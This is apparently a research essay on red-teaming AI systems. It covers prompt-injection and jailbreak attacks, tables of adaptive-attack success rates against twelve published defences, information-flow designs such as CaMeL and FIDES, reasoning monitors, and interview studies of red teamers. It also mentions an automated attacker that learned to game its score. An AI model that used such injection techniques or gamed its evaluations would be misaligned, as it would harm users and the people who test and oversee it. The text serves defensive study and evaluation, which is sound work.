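If real attackers rarely used machine-learning methods, security researchers could imitate them without learning much about models. The best-known evidence that they rarely do predates the current generation of chatbots. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) addressed an industry complaint that academic attacks on machine learning had little to do with real ones. Many academic attacks use a gradient, a calculation that shows how to alter an input to change a model's answer as much as possible. Computing it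 normally requires access to the model's internals.

They searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from such an attack. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the system's training data. The researchers studied a small subset of the rest and found decades-old evasion techniques.

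A 2021 contest had similar results. Competitors tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the query count was a poor measure of how much human effort each attack took.

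Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, had several layers that mixed machine learning with other methods. The early layers were meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that query a model many times to learn about it. An attacker had to get past every layer, and someone who studied only the deep-learning part would have missed most of them.

Academic research rarely considered such systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning. Only three estimated the cost of an attack in dollars, and none measured the human effort. They argue that a real attacker chooses the cheapest method that works, so a defender should deal with the most likely threats first.

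The answer given in the slides for "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" to whether the title is true is "We cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing data could hardly have settled the question, because it consisted of samples the detector was unsure about. A really successful attack would have made the detector confident in a wrong answer, so it would not have been in the data.

Later work has not settled the question either. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this. It adds that outsiders cannot see inside these detectors and are not supposed to be able to query them. Neither restriction applies to an AI model whose weights anyone can download, and the second does not apply to a public chatbot.

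*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that the assumptions behind all six of the most studied attacks on AI hold in some real uses, although researchers often give the attacker more access than a real one would have. A red team made up only of security researchers would therefore leave out attacks that are possible in practice, even if uncommon.

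Some of the skill in attacking language models has moved from mathematics to persuasion. In July 2026, Adam Gleave, who co-founded and runs the research organisation FAR.AI, discussed his team's tests of leading models on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. He said that, as a machine-learning researcher, he was surprised that "a lot of the most effective techniques aren't technical at all". He compared them to using social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving access or information, on a rather credulous person.

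This seems to favour the split, since security red teams routinely use social engineering. But the attackers in this case worked at a machine-learning organisation and had evidently learned the skill without changing profession. Gleave also said that the most potent attacks combine persuasion with optimisation, an automated search that makes an attack more reliable. Automated attackers may let security researchers run such a search without knowing much about how it works, though someone still has to build the tools and interpret the results.

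A war game at the SEI shows how the two kinds of skill complement each other in a larger system. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a blue team that planned the defence of a swarm of surveillance drones and a red team that planned attacks on it. A single human operator directed the swarm with help from a language-model agent, and a separate vision model looked for intruders. Both teams used a safety-engineering method that starts with the losses to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause them. The red team did not know how the system worked inside.

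The red team came up with 21 attacks. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful on paper. Many targeted the drones' sensors, batteries or rules of behaviour and had little to do with machine learning. One attack was designed to make the vision model overlook intruders, and the teams could not decide on paper whether it would get past the planned defences. Finding out required a practical test by someone able to attack a vision model. A team without machine-learning skills would have had to leave this attack unresolved, although a single paper exercise from one institute cannot show how often this happens.

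### Security methods as a defence

Prompt injection is the clearest case for giving security engineers a large part of the defence. A machine-learning team can train a model to ignore instructions hidden in an email, but it cannot guarantee that the model always will. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that careful design may keep a system secure even if its model is vulnerable.

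One such design is CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before the AI agent uses a tool, for instance to send an email, ordinary software checks these labels against fixed rules. The check does not depend on the model's judgement, so even if a hidden instruction misleads the model, the agent cannot carry out a forbidden action.

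The standard test for these systems is AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for AI agents with prompt injections built in. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and none of the kinds of injection it was meant to stop succeeded. The model had to process nearly three times as much text, which raises the cost, and a developer would have to rewrite an existing agent to use CaMeL. CaMeL's creators also showed that information could still leak through indirect channels.

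*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built by Microsoft researchers. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails and send the summary to a manager, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. FIDES labels that email as untrusted. It stops the planner, the part of the system that chooses the next step, from sending anything to an outside address while the planner's context contains untrusted material.

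With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. With the rules off, injections succeeded against both FIDES and the simpler planners, so the protection came from the rules rather than from a better model. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used o1, which is stronger at reasoning. The security engineering stopped the attacks, but the system's usefulness still depended partly on the machine learning.

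However, AgentDojo is a static test, and such tests had earlier made defences inside the model look much stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran a small adaptive attack on a third system, Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the average success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the researchers used one small model and one attack template, and did not try the strongest kinds of optimised attack.

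The rules themselves can be wrong. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, a system that trusts everything from the user will label the text as safe. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, warn that such systems can easily lose track of data at their boundaries and that deliberate exceptions to the rules are hard to audit. They built software for running AI agents and proved security theorems about it in Lean, a program that checks proofs by computer. Few machine-learning teams or conventional security teams have this expertise.

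These defences also act on what a model does and do little about what it writes. If a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon, the harm is in the answer, and there may be no email or payment for the software to block. Most of the protection then has to come from refusal training and filters, which both rely heavily on machine learning. If Gleave could have only one defence against such misuse, he would choose a monitor that reads the conversation, with the model made to reason before it answers. In his experience, jailbroken models still tend to write in their reasoning what they are about to do.

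Machine-learning researchers cannot supply the whole defence. Gleave considers account bans weak because resellers make new accounts cheap, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which is closer to fraud prevention than to machine learning. He also warns that defences may fail together if they rely on the same internal activity in a model. This is a risk when adding probes, small programs that check that activity for signs of misuse and take little computing power to run. A team that builds every layer with the methods it knows best could easily end up with defences that share this weakness.

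### Who attacks and who defends

The table lists what each pairing of professions is likely to miss if nobody on either side has learned the other profession's skills. Its entries are inferences from the cases above, not measurements.

| | Machine-learning team defends | Security engineers defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Security researchers attack** | Tampered training data and optimised attacks on the model; flaws in the surrounding software that the defenders hear about but cannot repair | Tampered training data and optimised attacks on the model; harmful answers that only better training or filters would reduce |
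| **Machine-learning researchers attack** | Stolen accounts, excessive permissions and ordinary software flaws; damage from model failures that nobody has tried to contain | Ordinary software flaws that the defenders overlooked; harmful answers that the attackers find but the defenders cannot train away |

The proposed split is in the top left. It is probably better than having machine-learning researchers on both sides, because someone at least looks at the accounts, permissions and software around the model. The split's main weakness is in how problems get fixed after the test. If the red team reports that the email assistant has permission to do too much, a defending team that only knows how to retrain the model may train it to be more careful and leave the permission in place.

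Adding one person to each side would fix much of this. A machine-learning researcher on the red team could attempt attacks that security researchers would miss, and a security engineer on the blue team could restrict what the assistant is allowed to do. The right mix depends on the product. Defending a chatbot that only answers questions takes mostly machine-learning skill, while an agent that can send email or move money needs security engineers from the start to decide what it may do when the model fails.

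## Experiments on defences tested by their authors and by others

Researchers who invent a defence for an AI model usually test it themselves and publish the results. Several times, other researchers have later attacked a batch of these defences and published their own results. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much the inventors missed, but not always why.

### Re-tests of image classifiers

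The early re-tests dealt with adversarial examples, images altered very slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting such images, drawn from seven recent papers, and evaded all ten.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and one partly. The team behind one of the six had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. The model still classified 32.8 per cent of images correctly under that team's best attack, but none under the attack by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

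The teams behind the two defences that survived had tested them well. One had already run every check that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The other had run a strong attack on its own defence and so claimed only about 16 per cent accuracy under attack, a figure the re-testers could not lower. Defenders can evidently test their own work properly, but most of the teams whose defences were re-tested had not.

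By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack by its creators, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still weakened all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using only existing tools. Many creators had reused an attack designed for another defence without adapting it to their own. In one case, Tramèr's team noticed an odd result in the creators' paper, read the code and found that the attack left out a standard step.

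In another case, Tramèr and colleagues thought the creators had done everything right, and they expected the defence to hold. One version of it had handled 30 per cent of images correctly under the creators' attack, but it handled only 11 per cent correctly under the new attack. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams before publishing. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not reply.

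The 2020 results are more informative than the earlier ones because most of the defences' creators knew they needed to test against an adaptive attack and wrote one, but still overestimated their defences.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The fourteen authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose twelve defences, of four types, against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add wording to the model's instructions, some train the model on known attacks, some filter its input or output, and two run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

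For each defence, the team picked the kinds of attack it thought most likely to work. It did not try to limit computation, because it wanted to know whether a defence could fail rather than how much computation was needed to break it. One automated attacker received the methods section of the defence's own paper and had 32 sessions of five attempts on each target. Another, a search program, had up to 800 queries per task. When it succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. The team checked the successful attacks by hand.

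The table shows the attack success rates. Some of the figures for static or weak attacks come from the paper's summary chart, as Willison (2025) describes it in *New prompt injection papers*.

| Defence | Type | Static or weak attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added wording | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added wording | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Added wording | 0% | 98% |
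| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues write that the creators of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Several figures in the "static or weak attack" column are higher because Nasr and colleagues measured them again. For the eight defences they tested on AgentDojo, they ran that benchmark's standard attack, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The creators of MetaSecAlign, for instance, had reported 2 per cent, and the new measurement was 5. For Model Armor, the chart shows 0 per cent, but the detailed results give 28.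 The 80 per cent for Data Sentinel is not quite comparable with the other figures, since it measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's, and an undefended model did about as well.

The rates also depend on the model behind the defence. With no added defence, the search program succeeded on every task against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on only 75 per cent of tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Adding Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini cut this to 47 per cent, and adding PIGuard cut it to 49 per cent. Some of the defences therefore gave partial protection. The re-testers believe a larger budget would have overcome it, but they did not test this.

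PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best, also made the assistant much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of its ordinary tasks without PIGuard and 39 per cent with it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

### People against a search program

The same team ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges paired a task with a model, and some added one of five defences. Contestants beat every challenge. They could watch what the AI agent did after each attempt, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

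The search program had also attempted 29 of these scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the program succeeded on 69 per cent. The comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the program had only one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the program. The program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and newer models may have narrowed or closed the gap.

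A defence can stop most individual attempts even when a large group of attackers breaks it. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4 per cent of submissions succeeded on any of the six models. On five of the six, the success rate was lower with MELON than without it. That level of protection might be enough against casual misuse, but not against a persistent attacker.

### Re-tests in 2026

Later re-tests have mostly found that static tests make defences look too strong, but their estimates of how much differ. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers several of the same defences. For each defence, it compares the highest success rate of any static attack with the highest of any adaptive attack. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7 per cent with static attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On another, it rose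 by 11.5 percentage points.

PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign each let through at most 50 per cent of these adaptive attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues had achieved success rates of 71, 89 and 96 per cent respectively. Neither team had developed these three defences, but the teams used different models, attacks and budgets. A developer that hired only the 2026 team would have thought much better of MetaSecAlign. That team was also proposing its own defence, which gave it a reason to look for weaknesses in the existing ones.

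*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups by an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The defences had to stop the model from revealing secrets that the testers had planted. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Software can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise harmful advice in general.

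*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) broke a published jailbreak defence, rebuilt it, and ran its own adaptive attack on the new version. The attackers had become defenders testing their own work, so the rebuilt defence now needs an outside test as much as the original did. The paper also cites a re-test of Circuit Breakers by Schwinn and Geisler, who made only three changes to an attack the defence's creators had used and succeeded every time against both released models, so the creators had come very close to finding the flaw themselves.

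### Why the re-tests are not a clean test of separation

The re-tests show that passing its creators' own tests is weak evidence that a defence works. The creators may have missed the flaws because they were testing their own work, but the re-testers also differed from them in several other ways that could explain the results.

One difference between insiders' and outsiders' tests is effort. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks on the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 13 per cent of the time when the attacker had 150 queries and 34 per cent when the same attacker had the full budget. If insiders had run the short test and outsiders the long one, the outsiders would have looked far better at finding flaws, even if their independence had made no difference.

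The search program of Nasr and colleagues also did better when it had information about the defence. Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any information and 95 per cent of the time with full details. Creators know their own defence too, so this knowledge doesn't explain why outsiders beat them. But the result does suggest that an outside team without those details would have found fewer successful attacks.

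The re-testers were also unusually good at this work. Carlini took part in the re-tests of 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2025, and Tramèr in the last two. These four papers therefore compare dozens of defence teams with one small circle of attackers, whose tests would probably have been better than most people's on most systems. The re-testers also worked later, so they could use attacks that did not exist when some of the defences' creators ran their tests.

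The attackers also chose which defences to test. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that a leading conference had accepted and that each illustrated a distinct idea. They reported on every defence they picked, so they did not hide any failures. Nasr and colleagues aimed for variety but left out designs such as CaMeL, in which untrusted text cannot change the agent's plan, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the fourteen researchers had helped to create CaMeL. Their technical reason for the omission is sound, and they say that such designs suit only some tasks and make an agent less useful. But we can't infer from their results what share of all defences would fail, because they left out a type that was likely to do well.

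Not all of the attackers were outsiders. Sitawarin had helped to create StruQ, Schulhoff had written the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that the paper cites, and Model Armor is a Google product. All three defences let through at least 90 per cent of the attacks. Other members of the team ran the attacks on StruQ, and neither Schulhoff's nor Sitawarin's role shows what a creator working alone would have found. Still, the team broke a defence even when its creator was a member. This fits the view that methods and effort matter more than who employs the attacker, although there are only three cases.

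Nasr and colleagues recommend that defenders still attack their own work. They advise academic researchers to spend time trying to break a new defence by hand, because its creators are "often in the best position to find its weaknesses". They also want creators to publish their code and give people an easy way to try attacks. They encourage AI companies to keep using human red teams and to tell those teams about every defence in the system.

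### The pollution auditors in Gujarat

The trial by Duflo and colleagues in India assigned its conditions at random. It tested whether outside auditors report more honestly when the client no longer chooses or pays them and someone checks their work. The auditors in both groups worked for outside firms, so the trial did not compare insiders with outsiders.

The new system covered 233 plants, and 240 stayed with the old one. Under the old system, a plant paid its auditor about 24,000 rupees on average. Under the new one, auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements. Technicians from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

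For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 73 per cent of plants as just under the legal limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it. The technicians found 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Under the new system, auditors reported 39 per cent of plants in that range, while the technicians found 14 per cent there. Some false reporting therefore continued despite random assignment, better pay and spot checks.

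The timing of the changes suggests that the bonus for accuracy made a difference. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while those reported under the old system hardly changed. The researchers had not randomised this step separately, so something else could have caused the jump.

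Average emissions from plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This happened because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator's records show that it kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations. The regulator later began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, which supported the research.

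Before the trial, Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant and could take away their licences for false reports, but false readings were still widespread. A regulator of AI developers could copy the parts of the reform that changed incentives. It could assign red teams to developers, pay them from a common fund and have another team repeat a random sample of their tests.

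Repeating a test would work less well for AI, though. A factory's emissions have a true value, and the typical re-measurement took place ten days after the audit. If a second red team breaks a model that the first one passed, the first team may have been dishonest, or just less skilled or less lucky. To pay red teams for accuracy, a regulator would need a known answer to compare their results with. It could, for example, have someone plant flaws in a test copy of the system and count how many the red team finds.

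The trial also dealt with a different failing from the one in the academic re-tests. Many auditors in Gujarat apparently reported readings they had never taken, whereas the researchers whose defences were broken had run real tests and mostly published their code. In 2020, nearly all of them accepted the new results. Central funding might stop a red team from hiding a flaw, but it would not help the team find one it had not thought to look for.

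### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether separation itself helps, researchers would need insiders and outsiders of equal skill to attack the same defences with the same budget and access. They cannot randomly assign who built an existing defence, but they could recruit about 50 teams and have each build a new one for the same email assistant.

Once a team finished, the organisers would freeze its defence so that everyone attacked the same version. The team would then attack its own defence, and so would a randomly chosen team that had built a different one. Both would get the same code, documents, computing power, number of queries and working hours, and neither would see the other's results. Every team would attack its own defence once and another team's once, so differences in skill would largely cancel out. Half the teams would start with their own defence and half with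 the other team's, which would cancel out the effect of practice.

The main result would be the share of target tasks on which each side's attack worked. Narisetty and colleagues have written a protocol for adaptive tests that could supply much of the rest of the design. It uses AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 security cases, and the attacker knows the defence's rules. It also measures how much useful work the defended agent still does and how often it stops to ask the user for approval. Without these measures, a team could win by building an assistant that refuses nearly everything. People would have to check the attacks scored as successful, because one of the automated attackers used by Nasr and colleagues learned to score highly without achieving anything real.

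The organisers should also record which flaws each side found, to see how much the two lists overlap. They could compare an outsider with a second insider by splitting each building team in two and having each half attack the team's defence separately, with the same budget as the outsiders.

Suppose the gap between the outsiders' and the insiders' success rates varies from one defence to another with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an invented but plausible figure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gap of 10 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the organisers would need about:

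(1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² ≈ 49 defences

The re-tests of 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2025 covered 44 defences in total, so this would be a large project. If the true gap were 20 points, about 13 defences would be enough.

The experiment should also vary pay at random. Half the teams would earn money for every flaw they found, including flaws in their own defence. In the other half, builders would earn a bonus if their defence passed and would choose which outside team got the next paid job. If insiders found fewer flaws than outsiders only when they profited from a clean result, a company could fix this by changing how it pays testers. If insiders also found fewer when paid for every flaw, the likely cause would be blind spots, and the company would need testers who had not built the defence. If insiders found more under both kinds of pay, familiarity with the system would be more useful than a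 fresh view.

In practice, outsiders often have less access than this design gives them. The organisers could add outside teams that can only send prompts to the finished assistant, and compare them with the outside teams that have the code. This would show how much a developer loses by not sharing its documents.

Teams that spend a few weeks on a defence will not know it as well, or care about it as much, as employees who have worked on a product for years. A large developer could run a more realistic experiment on its own filters. Each time it finished a new one, it would toss a coin to decide whether its own staff or an outside team with the same access and budget tested it first. The other team would then test the unchanged filter without seeing the first report. One developer might take years to collect enough filters, but several could pool their results.

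## What interviews with red teamers show

Until someone runs such an experiment, the most direct way to learn how employers and managers affect a red team is to ask its members. An early interview study, *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) by Inie, Stray and Derczynski, mainly covered the motives and methods of people who attacked language models on their own initiative. Later studies focused more on organisations. They didn't count flaws, so they can't show which arrangement finds the most, but they describe what happens when a red team finds something its managers would rather not know.

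### Early support for outside red teams

Bringing in outside red teams was a popular idea before most AI companies had much experience with them. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts about 50 practices for leading AI developers, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Fifty of the respondents agreed with the item on red teaming, which the researchers discuss under external scrutiny, and one strongly disagreed. This is the source of the 98 per cent figure that Feffer and colleagues cite, although only 25 of the respondents worked for the developers.

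Such a high figure means less than it seems to, because on average 85 per cent of respondents agreed with each practice. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording made it easier to agree. Support was lower for some kinds of outsider. Only 59 per cent of those who answered the question wanted rival developers to scrutinise one another. The survey had no questions about who should pay an outside red team or what should happen if a client disliked the team's findings.

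### Seventeen interviews in China

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harm to users or worked closely with those who did. The researchers found participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. More than half of the 17 had been red teaming for less than a year, and only two were women.

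The paper's table of participants lists nine people who worked in-house: five red teamers, three engineers who also did red teaming, and a product manager. Two worked for firms that red-team other companies' systems under contract. Five were university researchers, and one was an outside expert on a government project.

After two pilot interviews, the team held 15 more, which lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers separately labelled an initial batch of transcripts and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team grouped its final 266 labels into 31 categories and then into broader themes. Interviewing is a good way to discover what kinds of problem occur, but it can't show how common they are, especially with so few participants, all from one country and some recruited through each other. The findings also depend on participants describing their work accurately.

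### Attackers who also repair

Several participants worked in organisations that did not clearly separate red and blue teams. P9, an in-house red teamer, described a day in which he read about new threats, designed and ran attacks, and then sent other departments a report with suggested improvements. P11, an engineer at a fashion company, said her team divided up its app each day, attacked the different parts and worked out where and how to fix the problems. Ren and colleagues attribute this mixing of roles to limited resources, pressure to be efficient and the constant changes in generative AI. These are practical reasons, so the companies did not necessarily believe that combining the roles led to better tests.

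P11's team does seem to have both attacked and defended. P9's case is less clear, because the paper counts recommending repairs as blue-team work. In European bank tests, outside testers also recommend repairs, but they aren't part of the blue team. The paper may therefore overstate how often the same people attacked and defended.

### When managers want the defenders to win

Eleven participants said red teaming started only after the software had been built, and four mentioned tests just before public release. By then, a serious flaw can delay the product and force expensive changes. One participant, P7, said that on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later.

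P8 had a similar experience with a weather-forecasting system. Its leaders were pleased at first when his team got it to produce fake disaster reports, which they thought might attract attention on social media. But when the team also interrupted the sensors connected to the system, a flaw the defenders could not fix, the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. P8 told the interviewers that the leaders "want the blue team to win."

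Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. In their view, a red team that finds a basic design flaw threatens the money already spent on a product and the standing of the people who approved the design. They discuss this mostly as a problem within organisations and do not compare insiders with outsiders.

But Ren and colleagues' table lists P7 and P8 as outsourced red teamers, so working for a separate organisation evidently did not protect them from pressure to go easy on the defenders. This is an inference from the participants' jobs, which Ren and colleagues do not draw themselves.

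The source of the pressure is not entirely clear. P7 blamed his boss, who presumably worked for the contractor and may have wanted to keep the client happy. The paper variously describes the people who stopped P8's attack as "leadership" and as clients. Either way, a contractor that wants more work from its client has a conflict of interest like that of the Gujarat auditors.

In-house testers felt pressure too. When P11's team found that an app did not meet the standards for Apple's App Store, the results caused tension with the product side, and people joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. She did not describe anyone ordering the team to lose. The study shows that hiring a contractor is not enough to make a test independent. It can't show that contractors face worse pressure than in-house testers, because it had only two outsourced participants and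 did not count how many people in each group had felt such pressure.

These accounts also come only from the red teamers. P8's managers might have had a good reason to stop an attack that interfered with working sensors. If rules of engagement had established beforehand whether the red team could target the sensors, it would have been easier to tell a safety decision from an attempt to hide a flaw.

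Clients and managers can also limit a test from the start by deciding what the attackers look for. P13, the outside expert, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. His job was to see whether a government chatbot would produce any of them. P10, an in-house red teamer at a social media company, also worked from a list of banned keywords. Both tasks were narrow, and neither was likely to reveal a harm that the people who wrote the lists had not thought of.

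Some of the university researchers had more freedom over whom to tell. P15 and P16 said that academic red teamers often took their findings directly to regulators, whereas companies mostly tried to avoid regulators' attention. P3, who worked for an e-commerce company, said the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry at complying with AI safety rules, because regulators would go after the worst. An outsider with no client to lose may therefore be much freer to report findings than an outsourced red teamer, although both work for a separate organisation.

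### Team size and status

In a government project P7 described, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. P4's red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues take such cases as evidence that companies treat red teaming as marginal work.

The difference in numbers is weak evidence for this, since blue teams are usually larger. The paper also says red teams were consistently small, but its table includes one of 50 people and another of 20 to 30. The difference in rank probably matters more. A junior who finds a flaw in a system's design has to persuade a senior engineer to change it. P7 said being outnumbered also put the red team under considerable social pressure. Moving the juniors into the defenders' team would not give them more authority. A senior control team, as in the European bank tests, could take their findings to someone who outranks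 the engineers.

P7's team gained influence by using ChatGPT to produce many more variations of its test material, and eventually the red team, not the blue team, led the exercises. Most of the other participants distrusted automated red-teaming tools, which they found inaccurate or poorly suited to their work.

Low status also affects who gets the most unpleasant tasks. P3 said men at her company complained about reviewing AI-generated pornography or left, and managers gradually gave the work to women, apparently because they thought women were less likely to quit. Participants said most companies offered no formal psychological support.

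### What contractors are not told, and what they do not report

A separate organisation can take part in a break-fix cycle only if it learns what happened to its findings. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) found that this feedback was rare. The researchers interviewed 26 people from industry, government, academia and elsewhere, including contracted red teamers and participants in public events. Nearly all the interviews took place in the second half of 2023, so practice may have changed. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks and by referral, and one of the two organisations behind the study had helped to host the DEF CON contest.

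An expert in auditing algorithms, identified by the pseudonym David, said the developer had told his team it might use their prompts to update its safety filters. He never learned whether it did. Contractors in his position cannot check whether a flaw has been fixed, so nobody finds out unless the developer checks or hires someone else to.

Confidentiality agreements can also keep developers from learning about safety problems. Contracted red teamers usually had to sign these agreements, and some decided not to tell the company about a safety problem, in case doing so would stop them from discussing it in public later. Sinha and colleagues propose a right to publish after a grace period, which would remove much of the reason for keeping quiet.

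An academic whom Singh and colleagues call Emma found her contracts with several companies mostly beneficial, but said she did not need the money. People who live on this temporary work, without employment benefits, are in a different position. Another participant, Philip, suggested paying red teamers from both public funds and philanthropic foundations. This would deal with the conflict of interest, but it would not oblige a developer to tell red teamers what it had fixed.

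In-house red teamers also have no guarantee that their findings will lead to repairs. Jasmine, who worked on AI safety in industry, could change how her company trained a model but not how customers adapted or used it. She complained that the people who knew how to reduce harm were often far removed from those with the power to do so. Having red teamers work alongside the people who train the model would not speed up repairs that depend on product staff or customers.

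### Familiarity and creativity

P5, a university researcher, told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws connected with that training and end up "being less creative". This supports the argument from blind spots, but P5 was not an insider describing his own habits.

Singh and colleagues found that people who know too little about a model don't know where to look, while people who know it well can become complacent and keep looking for familiar failures. They consider "independence of mind", a term from financial auditing, more important for a red team than the strict independence expected of an auditor, because a red team's job is to help the organisation improve.

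Knowledge of a defence clearly helped the search program that Nasr and colleagues used against MELON. The same knowledge could still narrow a person's imagination, because people, unlike programs, can get used to their colleagues' way of thinking. Neither interview study tested this. A developer could test it by giving the same documents to two similar groups of people, one that had worked with the defenders for months and one that had no previous contact with them.

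P13's manager also narrowed the search, telling the red team to use its imagination and avoid attacks already documented online because the engineers would have fixed those. Skipping these attacks saves time if the engineers did fix them, but the red team never checks whether they did. The re-test of Circuit Breakers showed that some published attacks keep working after small changes.

Attackers with similar training and materials can also share blind spots. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who created or reused datasets of hostile prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although some recognised that they needed help judging certain harms. The researchers invited 16 industry practitioners, but only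 three agreed to take part, so the study reveals little about company red teams.

Twenty participants treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and two treated it as detecting unacceptable content. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to training in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, or in natural-language processing. But in their table, three of the five participants who listed natural-language processing as an area of expertise took the search view, so professional background alone is a poor guide to how someone will attack a model.

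The choice of data may matter more. Ten participants reused existing datasets and often adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. Two drew on AdvBench, a widely used collection, and one of them found that many of its prompts differed only superficially. If a developer's own red team and an outside one both start from AdvBench, they are likely to overlook many of the same harms, even if they have no contact.

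## How companies combine attack and defence in-house

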